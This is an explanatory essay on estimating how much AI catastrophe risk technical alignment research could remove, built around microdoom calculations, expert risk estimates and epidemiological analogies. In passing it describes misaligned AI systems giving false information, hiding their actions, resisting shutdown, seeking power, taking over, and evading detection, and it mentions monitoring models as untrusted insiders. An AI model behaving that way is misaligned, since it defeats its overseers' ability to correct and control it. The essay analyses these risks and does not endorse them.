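# Estimating the share of AI catastrophe risk that technical alignment research can address

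## How the share enters a calculation of risk averted per researcher

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently without power over its own future. Some people who work on preventing one have tried to calculate how much one additional researcher lowers its probability, which might help a student choose a career or a donor choose a cause. The calculation requires a figure for the share of the risk that research could remove if far more people did it. Nobody has measured this share, so people guess it, often without saying so, and the result is proportional to the guess.

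Press coverage often uses the word "doom" for the whole subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the word a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using powerful AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Misalignment belongs mainly to the second kind. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or deployers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also applies the term to goals that conflict with the intentions of society at large. To keep pursuing such goals, a system might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown. The fear is that this ends in loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it could end in extinction.

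Technical alignment research is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's programme. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Part of the programme aims to train a model that has the right goals. People struggle to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so the researchers use AI to help with the judging, then train the model on the improved feedback. The rest of the programme prepares for the possibility that training has failed. It treats the model as an untrusted insider in a company, restricting what the model can access and monitoring what it does.

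AI governance is a different kind of work from technical alignment research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines it as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, including laws, institutions and company rules. Shah and colleagues, who work on the technical side, call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and also want common standards, because competition could push developers to skimp on safety. A calculation of the risk averted per alignment researcher should therefore exclude any part of the risk that only a law could remove.

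### The microdoom

The usual unit for these calculations is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the absolute probability of existential catastrophe. It resembles the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced for comparing everyday risks. Because the microdoom measures absolute probability, a fall from 20% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 70% to 60%. Both are 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, although the first halves the risk and the second cuts it by only a seventh.

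With about 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves roughly 8,000 present lives in expectation. The most effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving that many lives through them would cost about $40 million. This conversion assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, so it overstates the lives saved if people would instead survive but lose all say over what happens.

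Part of the appeal of microdooms is that two people can use them to compare projects even if they disagree widely about how many humans will ever live, and so about what the long-run future is worth. They do need to agree on how long the dangerous period lasts, because research that makes one decade safer reduces total risk by less if nine more dangerous decades follow.

### Jurkovic's model

Published calculations of this kind are rare. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* is by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was trying to choose a career in 2026. The student looked for such a calculation, couldn't find one and built one with the help of an AI model. Nikola Jurkovic made an earlier attempt in 2023. Jurkovic called its models extremely naive, which is fair, but the calculation is short and simple enough that it is easy to follow how it produces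 its number.

The main version has three inputs:

- N, the current workforce: 350 people.
- N\*, an "ideal" workforce, large enough to lower the risk much further than the present one does: 100,000 people.
- R, the absolute fall in risk between having no workforce and having the ideal one: 20 percentage points.

Jurkovic then assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the workforce adds the same expected progress. Going from 350 people to 700 helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. A curve that behaves this way, starts at zero with a single person and reaches R at the ideal size is

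risk removed by N people = R × ln N / ln N\*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The effect of one more person is the slope of this curve at the current size. The slope of ln N is 1/N, so

effect of one more person = R / (N × ln N\*)

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, so the result is 0.20 / (350 × 11.51), or 0.0000496, which is about 50 microdooms. (Jurkovic reports 49, a difference due to rounding.) Taken at face value, this estimate means that one more career in AI safety saves about 400,000 present lives in expectation.

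The ideal size has little effect on the result, though it seems the most speculative of the three inputs, because it enters only through its logarithm. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10 million people, lowers the result from 50 microdooms to 35. The current size matters more. A 2025 tally found about 600 full-time equivalents at technical AI safety organisations, and using 600 instead of 350 lowers the result to 29 microdooms. That tally probably misses people who do safety work elsewhere, and including them would lower the result further. The result is directly proportional to R, which, unlike the current size, can't be checked by counting anything.

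The logarithm of 350 is a little over half the logarithm of 100,000, so on this curve the first 350 people have already removed 10.2 of the 20 points, and the next 99,650 would remove the remaining 9.8. The existing workforce has therefore averted an average of about 290 microdooms per person, nearly six times as much as the next person to join would avert. Dividing the field's total achievement by its head count overstates a newcomer's expected contribution by the same factor.

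Jurkovic also gives a linear variant, in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points and each added person contributes equally, about 10 microdooms (0.10 / 9,650). This variant is more optimistic about what 10,000 people could achieve, since the logarithmic curve yields only 5.8 points over the same growth. Its estimate for the next person is a fifth as large only because it spreads the gains evenly, while the logarithmic curve assigns most of them to people who join early. In a last variant, Jurkovic lets talent vary so that a tenth of the people have nine tenths of the impact. The median professional then averts 31 microdooms, while the mean is 286.

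These figures are all for one added career. Dividing them by the years worked gives a figure per researcher-year. For example, 50 microdooms per career is 5 a year over ten years, but fewer than 2 a year over thirty.

Logarithmic returns are open to dispute. One commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, another estimate of this type, imagined someone who thinks that no individual, however brilliant, will solve the problem alone, but that an organisation of the right people might. Under logarithmic returns, a hundredfold increase in talent is about seven doublings, each adding the same small amount to a tiny starting chance, so the total would still be very small. The imagined person thinks certain combinations of that much talent could succeed. On this view, the value of one more researcher depends on whom they join, which the formula leaves out.

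### What the 20 points contain

Jurkovic doesn't derive the 20 points from anything. They are an input, and the disclaimer attached to the models says only that they assume a total risk from AI above 20%. So R packs two separate judgements into one number: how large the total risk is, and what fraction of it the work could remove. Written out,

R = total risk × share removed

and the same 20 points can come from very different beliefs. Someone who puts the total risk at 25% needs a share of 80% to get there. Someone who puts it at 80% needs only 25%. The first person thinks that the world is fairly safe and that research can fix nearly everything still wrong with it; the second thinks that catastrophe is the likely outcome and that research can dent it. They disagree about almost everything and arrive at the same 50 microdooms.

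People at least argue about the total risk in public. Axios collected several well-known estimates in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates describe different events, since Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's doesn't mention extinction. Researchers may also use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Still, the estimates show a problem with Jurkovic's input of a 20-point reduction. If the total risk is 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, there aren't 20 points to remove. If it is 20%, the top of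 his range, removing 20 points means removing all of the risk, which would make the share 100%.

The share gets much less attention, and it can vary more. With Jurkovic's workforce figures, each percentage point of R (the total risk multiplied by the share) is worth about 2.5 microdooms. With a total risk of 20%, the result is 50 microdooms if research could remove all of it, 25 if it could remove half and 5 if it could remove a tenth. Jurkovic concluded that every version of the model puts the value of one more professional at one microdoom "at the very least". That is true for the inputs Jurkovic tried, but not if R is below 0.4 points. With a total risk of 10%, R is that low when the share is under 4%. Someone could reasonably choose such a share if they think that alignment is too hard to solve in the time available, or that developers would ignore the solution.

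Using the model's share unchanged is risky for two reasons. The 350 people are the AI safety workforce in general, and Jurkovic doesn't separate out alignment researchers, so the 20 points may include risk that only better laws or company decisions would remove. The 20 points are also measured from a starting point where nobody works on AI safety, so they aren't a share of the risk that remains today.

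### Whether to take the result literally

Jurkovic suggested that if GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, cared only about saving as many lives as possible, it would recommend AI safety groups almost exclusively. A reader of Jurkovic's post objected on more general grounds, citing *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell. Karnofsky argued that it is a mistake to judge a donation solely by an explicit formula with guesses for inputs. He argued that even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high, the result needs a correction towards what one would have expected before making the calculation, and that rougher estimates need larger corrections.

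Most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over a perfect 5 from three, because three reviews are little evidence and most restaurants are not perfect. The mathematical version averages the prior expectation and the new estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the value of ordinary good actions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of a new one at 10. If the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, so that the true value could easily be zero or 20, the corrected value is about 0.1, barely above the prior expectation of zero.

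Microdoom figures spread over orders of magnitude, so the correction would be applied to their logarithms, an extension that GiveWell allows for. Suppose someone expected half a microdoom from a typical career in a young and speculative field, and trusted the model's estimate of 50 as much as that expectation. The corrected estimate would be 5, the geometric mean of the two. But the half microdoom is invented for this example, and a realistic figure is hard to choose. Karnofsky concedes that the right comparison group is unclear even for ordinary charities. It is harder still to find one for AI safety careers, because we have no data on how often civilisations survive building advanced AI.

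The objection seriously weakens the comparison with other charities. Karnofsky found that the longer GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found, even for health programmes, where researchers can count the deaths afterwards. Nobody can check estimates for AI safety that way. The formula is also biased, because it can't give a negative result when R is positive. Other readers pointed out that some safety work may make matters worse, and that a new hire may take a post that someone equally good would have filled.

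None of this shows that the true value is small. In a later exchange, Karnofsky agreed that the adjustment defeats the case for existential-risk charities only when they rely on the claim that even a tiny chance of saving the world is worth funding, with no strong argument that they can affect the outcome. For AI safety, that argument needs reasons to think that research could remove a sizable share of the risk, such as a tenth or half.

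GiveWell still builds such models, both to compare programmes and to make sure that it has thought through the relevant issues. A rough model of AI risk can serve much the same purposes. The figure of 50 microdooms is a poor basis for choosing between alignment research and malaria nets, but it is more useful when two people who both care about AI risk reach answers that differ tenfold. If they agree on the number of researchers and the shape of the curve, the whole difference must come from their estimates of the total risk or the share, and they can argue about those directly.

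## Deciding which share to estimate

People who argue about the share of AI risk that alignment research can address are often estimating different quantities. One person could say 80% and another 10% without disagreeing about the facts. The first may mean that most AI catastrophes would start with a misaligned system. The second may agree, but give a lower number because they expect the research to arrive too late or developers to ignore it.

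An invented example shows how the meanings differ. Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and 80% of that risk comes from misalignment (the misalignment fraction). Suppose also that an ideal research effort has no deadline and every developer would apply its results. (A 2021 survey asked researchers about an ideal effort.) If it succeeded in nine out of ten of the worlds where alignment would otherwise fail, it would remove 72% of the total risk. A realistic effort has a deadline. If a much larger field solved alignment in time in a quarter of those worlds, and developers applied the solution half of the time, the research would remove 10% of the total risk, or 2 percentage points. One more researcher joining a field of 350 would then remove about 10 microdooms, by a formula given later in this section.

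The calculation should use the 10%, which is the fraction of today's AI catastrophe risk that a large, specified increase in alignment research would remove. We call this fraction the addressable share, or f. Using 80% instead would overstate the value of a career eightfold.

Epidemiologists make similar distinctions when they estimate how much disease comes from smoking or dirty water. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, separate attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the disease that people would not have today if their past exposure had been lower. Avoidable burden is the future disease that a change in exposure now could prevent. The addressable share resembles avoidable burden, because people who join the field now can't change how much research was done ten years ago.

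Either burden also depends on what one compares the present with. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists several options. The theoretical minimum is the exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone can reach it. A plausible minimum is imaginable but not necessarily likely, a feasible minimum is one that some population has already reached, and a cost-effective minimum also takes expense into account. For diarrhoea, the study uses a plausible minimum at which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, among other things. The ideal alignment effort is an even more demanding comparison, closer to the theoretical minimum.

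The share also depends on how the cause is removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, uses the example of obesity. Better diets, mass liposuction and a catastrophe that left people thin would all reduce it, but with very different effects on the number of deaths, so no single number of deaths would disappear "without obesity". Likewise, no single amount of risk would disappear "without misalignment". A training method that gave every model the right goals would end misalignment, and so would a worldwide ban on capable AI, but the ban would also prevent people from misusing such systems. An estimate of f therefore has to be for a specific intervention, such as increasing the number of alignment researchers from 350 to 100,000.

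### Splitting the share into three factors

The addressable share is a product:

f = m × s × u

- m, the misalignment fraction, is the fraction of total AI catastrophe risk that comes from misalignment.
- s, the solution chance, is the chance that the extra research solves alignment in time, in worlds where alignment would otherwise fail.
- u, the use chance, is the chance that every developer who matters applies the solution once it exists.

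In the example, 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 gives 0.10.

The chance s applies only to worlds where the present field would fail to solve alignment, because in other worlds extra researchers have no misalignment risk left to remove. Worlds where the present field would fail are more likely to have a hard problem or little time, so s is lower than the chance that a large field would solve alignment across all possible worlds. Similarly, the use chance applies only to worlds where alignment would have failed without the extra research but succeeded with it. Fierce competition between developers may be more common in those worlds than elsewhere.

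Both s and u must also refer to the same solution. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses the "safety tax", which is whatever developers give up to make a system safe, often performance. It gives the example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010. This would prevent a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up that much performance. Counting it as a solution therefore puts s near 100% and u near zero. If only solutions with no safety tax count, u is high and s is much lower. An estimate can use either definition, but it would be a mistake to combine the high s from the first with the high u from the second, because nobody has proposed a solution that has both.

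A broad definition of misalignment can also be misleading. Levine points out that one could name "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer and attribute 100% of cases to it, without learning anything about how to prevent them. Similarly, counting more kinds of failure as misalignment can raise m, but unless researchers can also fix those failures, s has to fall to compensate.

The formula simplifies by treating alignment as either solved or unsolved. Research that only made systems somewhat safer would still remove some risk, so s has to include a rough allowance for that reduction. Research might also uncover evidence so alarming that governments order a slowdown. The formula leaves out this effect, which would reduce the risk even if alignment remained unsolved.

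### Measuring from today's field

Because Jurkovic's 20 points run from a field of practically zero, the curve needs a new starting point before it can use f. Let p be today's total risk, N the current field and N\* the enlarged one. If each doubling still adds the same expected progress, growth from N to n people removes

p × f × ln(n/N) / ln(N\*/N)

This is zero at the current size and reaches p × f at the enlarged size. Its slope at the current size is

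effect of one more person = p × f / (N × ln(N\*/N))

With 350 people now and 100,000 later, N\*/N is about 286, and its natural logarithm is 5.65. If p × f is 20 points, the result is 0.20 / (350 × 5.65), or about 101 microdooms, compared with 50 in Jurkovic's version. The results differ because growth from one person to 100,000 takes nearly 17 doublings, while growth from 350 takes only about eight, so each doubling accounts for about twice as much of the 20 points.

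On Jurkovic's own curve, only 9.8 of the 20 points are left, and entering 9.8 in the new formula gives 50 microdooms again, so Jurkovic's original answer was not too low by half. The figure of 101 is right only for someone who thinks that all 20 points are still available. If today's risk is 30%, Jurkovic's curve implies an f of 33%, which is 9.8 divided by 30. Dividing the full 20 points by 30 gives 67%, which credits future researchers with work that the present field has already done.

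The result now depends more on the size of the enlarged field. Raising that size to 10 million people lowers the result from 101 microdooms to 56, while lowering it to 3,500 raises the result to 248. Claiming that ten times as many people could remove 20 points is much bolder than claiming that 286 times as many could. A value of f is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states how much research it would take.

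### The average researcher and the next one

Dividing the whole field's estimated impact by the number of people in it can mislead, even if the estimate is good. Someone considering a career in AI safety did this in a 2022 table of career values. They gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field.

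This average overstates the marginal effect, which is the risk removed by one more researcher, as it does on Jurkovic's curve. One commenter objected that a field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance that a field of 1,000 has.

Suppose that 1,000 people have a 10% chance of success and 500 would have had 8%. The average is 100 chances in a million per person. But the second 500 people added only 2 points between them, and under logarithmic returns the next person adds about 29 in a million. The table's author accepted the objection and added a correction, which asks how much it would hurt to halve the field and then lets each new person's contribution shrink exponentially. With the same 8% and 10%, this curve gives about 18 in a million. So two people can agree about the whole field, and about half of it, and still differ by a factor of 1.6 over the next researcher. (To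 turn any of these figures into microdooms, one has to multiply by the probability that such a scenario arises.)

The author did have a good reason to use an average in another sense. A few researchers probably do most of the valuable work, and newcomers can't tell in advance whether they will be among them, so their expected contribution is the mean for people like them, not the lower median. This reasoning accounts for differences in talent but not for diminishing returns, which would apply even if everyone were equally talented.

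The commenter proposed thinking in doublings instead, and suggested that the next doubling of effort might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. The Pennsylvania student's 2026 calculation uses 5% as its default, although the student admits that nobody has measured it. Growth from 350 people to 100,000 is about eight doublings. If each one removed 5% of the remaining risk, together they would remove 34% of today's risk, and at 10% each they would remove 58%. An f of around 10% means only about 1.3% per doubling, so it is inconsistent with an estimate of 5% per doubling.

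### Why the shares of research and governance need not sum to 100%

When a catastrophe depends on more than one thing, the shares of risk that different kinds of work can remove need not add up to 100%. If alignment research can remove 40% of the risk, governance and everything else don't necessarily account for the other 60%. Suppose alignment research fails with a probability of 50% and governance fails with a probability of 40%, independently of each other. The share each can remove depends on whether both must succeed to prevent a catastrophe or only one.

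| | Safety needs both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 70% | 20% |
| Fixing research alone removes | 30 points (43% of the risk) | 20 points (100%) |
| Fixing governance alone removes | 20 points (29%) | 20 points (100%) |
| Only fixing both removes | 20 points (29%) | nothing further |

If safety requires both research and governance to succeed, the chance of surviving is 50% × 60%, or 30%. In 20 of every 100 worlds both fail, and fixing only one would not prevent catastrophe. The separate shares therefore sum to only 71%. If either is enough, catastrophe happens only in those 20 worlds, and fixing either one prevents it. Each share is then 100%, and they sum to 200%.

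Progress in governance also changes the value of research differently in the two cases. Suppose new laws cut the chance that governance fails from 40% to 10%. If safety needs both research and governance to succeed, fixing research now removes 45 percentage points of risk, up from 30, because good research is less likely to be wasted. If either is enough, fixing research removes only 5 points, down from 20. Someone who expects strong regulation could reasonably become more or less eager to fund alignment research, depending on which case they assume.

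Shares that sum to more than 100% are routine in epidemiology. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, list the shares of heart disease in the European Union that come from diet, high blood pressure, tobacco and other risk factors, and the total is 269%. Many heart attacks happen only when several factors are present at once, so each case is counted in full under every factor whose removal would have prevented it.

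Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, show the overlap. Among men in Taiwan, they attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to the two in combination. Ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths and ending betel chewing 45.6%, since either would prevent the combined cases. These shares sum to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%. Their method assumes that two sufficient sets of causes are never completed at the same moment. For AI, that assumption would rule out the worlds where bad research and bad governance are each enough to cause a catastrophe, and it is because of those worlds that the shares can also sum to less than 100%.

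The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the "either is enough" structure to AI. They describe four ways that humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals.

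Any one of these is enough. Their definition of destruction differs a little from extinction or permanent disempowerment. It includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes AI rule that leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. It covers a few thousand years.

The paper compares the situation to tossing up to four coins in turn, where humanity dies only if every coin lands tails. If each layer of protection fails half the time, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Cutting the alignment layer's failure chance from 50% to 10% lowers the risk to 1.25%, a reduction of 80%. Because the failure chances multiply, this share would be the same whatever the other layers' failure chances were, as long as the improvement in alignment didn't change them. The number of percentage points removed, however, depends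 on the other layers. The paper also models a person who puts most hope in a ban and arrives at a risk of 48%. For that person, the same proportional improvement in alignment would remove about 38 percentage points instead of 5.

Multiplying also magnifies disagreements. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance of working gets a risk of one in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. (The paper applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which actually differs by less than a factor of three.) Similarly, two people who differ threefold on each of m, s and u will differ 27-fold on f, the addressable share.

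The 80% figure is based on the assumption that better alignment research does not affect the other layers, but it might. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If progress in alignment made a ban less likely in this way, raising its chance of failure from 50% to 70%, the research would remove 72% of the risk instead of 80%. They concede that the size of this effect is hard to estimate, and the effect is not a reason to let every accident happen.

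The layers may also fail together. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one technique. Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. Correlation also matters for the survival stories. The systems that remain misaligned after much better research would probably be unusually good at hiding it, which would make them harder to detect. If the chance that detection fails rose to 80% in those worlds, and the ban were also less likely, the research would remove 55% of the risk.

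Each structure fits AI only in part. A ban on powerful systems would be a substitute for alignment research, while a law requiring developers to apply a costly solution would be a complement to it. The formula for f can handle both, because the complement raises u and the substitute lowers today's risk by preventing some catastrophes that research might otherwise have prevented. But an estimate of f then depends partly on a forecast of what governments will do, so people with different forecasts should expect different answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophe scenarios as well as the numbers in them, so averaging the numbers won't resolve the disagreement.

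The overlap also means that funders should not divide a budget in proportion to the shares. Some philosophers and health researchers favour such a rule for medicine, by which a disease that causes 10% of all suffering receives 10% of the research money. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, objects that illnesses never have a single cause and that the rule ignores the cost of the research. If either research or governance alone would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, each has a share of 100%, and the money should go to whichever is cheaper.

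## Separating misalignment from the other causes of catastrophe

The misalignment fraction, m, is the share of AI catastrophe risk that would disappear if every AI system did what its developers and deployers intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who use AI to do harm, misaligned systems, or complex interactions that nobody planned. Much of the debate concerns four routes to catastrophe other than takeover by misaligned AI: a small group seizing power with obedient AI, a gradual loss of human influence through economic competition, deliberate misuse, and war.

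### What alignment would change on each route

A complete solution to alignment would prevent takeover by misaligned AI. The usual reason to expect such a takeover is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have a motive to take them from people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends this argument against the objection that a moderate amount of power is usually enough. It replies that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. More power always helps with a goal like "maximize pleasure", whereas a goal like "have fun tonight" is soon satisfied. The paper calls the argument credible but not established. Anyone who finds the objection more convincing should expect fewer misaligned systems to attempt a takeover, and should choose a lower m.

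A small group could also use obedient AI to take over. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or side with an uprising. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that people who control such systems could seize power covertly, or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. The plotters would need AI that is aligned with them, because they couldn't rule through systems that ignored their instructions. A complete solution to alignment would therefore leave most of this risk in place and might increase it. It would help where plotters give AI systems control of armed force, because they can't easily use people to supervise those systems, and a misaligned one could keep the power for itself.

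The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, doubts that a company could stage such a coup. The chief executive would need accomplices among the alignment researchers and security staff, much as a hospital director would need accomplices to have political enemies killed through medical errors. Alexander finds a government coup scarier, but expects that most people would probably be fine even under a dictator, who would have little reason to be brutal in a world of plenty. Whether that counts as an AI catastrophe depends on the definition, since only a few people would still have power over humanity's future. Leaving such outcomes out of the total risk raises m.

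People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70%. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink, and production responds less to what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

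Attempts to repair one part of this system can weaken another. If the state redistributes the profits from AI, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but lose their say over the future, and a worse one in which they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outcompete them.

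Every AI system in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If economic or political turmoil halted that improvement, people might regain influence before the loss became permanent. This would lower the total risk and raise m, since less of the remaining risk would come from economic competition.

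Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates it from misalignment because a system may accurately follow a harmful human purpose. But the classification depends on whose purpose the system is supposed to follow. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and a terrorist tricks it into helping anyway. The model has failed to do what its developer intended, and better training might have prevented that. If the terrorist instead runs a private copy with the safeguards removed, the model is doing what its deployer wants, so there is no misalignment for research to fix. An estimate of m can reasonably include the first case, as long as the solution chance also covers research on resisting such tricks.

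War is mostly outside m. Alexander worries that a country about to lose the race to build superintelligence might launch a nuclear attack on the country about to win. Alignment would prevent a war that began because a military system acted against its orders. It would not remove the rivalry between countries, and could make that rivalry worse, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is more valuable than one that might turn on its owner.

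### Critch's figures

Few people publish separate numbers for these routes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 85%. Critch attributes 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and the other 50 to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but the economy gradually stops serving them.

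Building and maintaining machines requires industries such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, but not healthcare, education or entertainment, which serve people. Critch expects competition to favour the industries that machines need until they can sustain an economy without humans. He expects pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict to then kill everyone, most likely between 2040 and 2050.

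This resembles the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Critch also expects between 1% and 10% of humans to willingly tolerate the change and gain power as it goes on. Critch's informal impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, is that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't show that such people would get their way against everyone else. But if they did, their AI systems could be perfectly obedient, so Critch says that technical work on obedience does not address this part of the risk.

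On these figures, work on obedience can address at most 35/85 of the risk, or about 41%. The figures cover only extinction. Including futures in which people survive without power would change the fraction, but the direction is unclear.

Critch also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong and, in the discussion there, quoted a passage that puts 44 points of the later risk between 2030 and 2040, while the essay puts 40. Both give the figure as 80% of the 50 points, which is 40, so the 44 is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft. The difference affects only the timing, because the calculation of m needs only the 35% and the 50%, which are the same in both places. Critch also explained in the discussion that the 35% and the 50% don't overlap: if an AI system escapes control and then builds an economy that kills everyone, the extinction counts towards the 35%.

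Even 41% is too high a value to enter in the formula for f, because the two dangers come one after the other. In Critch's forecast, humanity survives the first AGI systems in 65 of every 100 worlds, then dies out in 50 of those 65 (77%). If a complete solution to alignment rescued the 35 worlds that would have lost control early, and they then faced the same 77% risk, 27 of them would be lost anyway and only about 8 would be saved. The solution would therefore remove 8 of the 85 points of risk, or less than 10%.

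The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every world where researchers solve alignment and developers use the solution as saved. The simplest correction is to multiply m by the chance that a rescued world survives everything that comes later. Here that chance is 15/65, or 23%, which reduces 41% to 9.5%.

### Whether aligned AI would reduce the other risks

One could object that aligned AI would make the later dangers easier to handle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. They also propose better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If AI advisers helped them see where the economy was heading and agree on a policy, they might well prevent extinction,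 and a gradual process would give them years to try.

This is a good reason to doubt the 77%, but not to keep it and ignore the correction. Critch's later risk already applies to worlds where people kept control of the first AGI systems, so these worlds would presumably have AI advisers too. Someone who thinks the advisers would usually succeed should lower the later risk everywhere. If it were 20% instead of 77%, it would add 13 points to the first 35, for a total risk of 48%. The misalignment fraction would then be 73%, and a complete solution would remove 28 points, or 58% of the risk. People who agree on the danger from misaligned AI can therefore get results that differ sixfold because they disagree about how obedient AI would affect society.

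How much aligned AI would help depends on who directs it. An obedient system could help citizens bargain with their government or help a general plan a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They don't think this is inevitable, since an alignment method could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without raising the risk of misuse. To limit misuse, they recommend making systems more robust, using control methods, and above all good governance. Critch has likewise argued that the value of safety work depends on who applies it.

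If obedient AI is more likely to end up serving a few people than everyone, worlds where alignment research prevents a misalignment catastrophe would be more dangerous than worlds where none would have happened anyway, and the correction for the remaining risk should be larger. People who worry mainly about coups can therefore agree that misalignment is a serious danger and still think alignment research can address only a small share of the total risk.

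### Other estimates of the fraction

Alexander also gives figures in stages. He starts with a 20% chance that the first AI systems able to eliminate humanity, with no plausible way for people to stop them, will want to do so. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war. That is 30% of the remaining 80%, or 24 percentage points, so the total is 44%.

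The misalignment fraction is then at least 20/44, or 45%, and higher if partly misaligned AI causes many of the other 24 points. This is close to Critch's 41%, but the correction for later risks is much smaller. Worlds saved from misalignment face a 30% risk from other causes, compared with 77% under Critch's estimates, so 14 of the 20 survive and completely solving alignment removes about 32% of the total risk.

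The broadest evidence on how experts divide the risk is older. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
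- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training, and humans lose all influence or die out once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
- Someone intentionally misuses AI outside such a war.

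There was also an option for other scenarios. The first three scenarios involve misalignment, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%. The medians for the separate scenarios were between 10% and 12.5% each, so any three add up to at most 37.5%. Adding them to estimate m would give too low a number, because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of their total.

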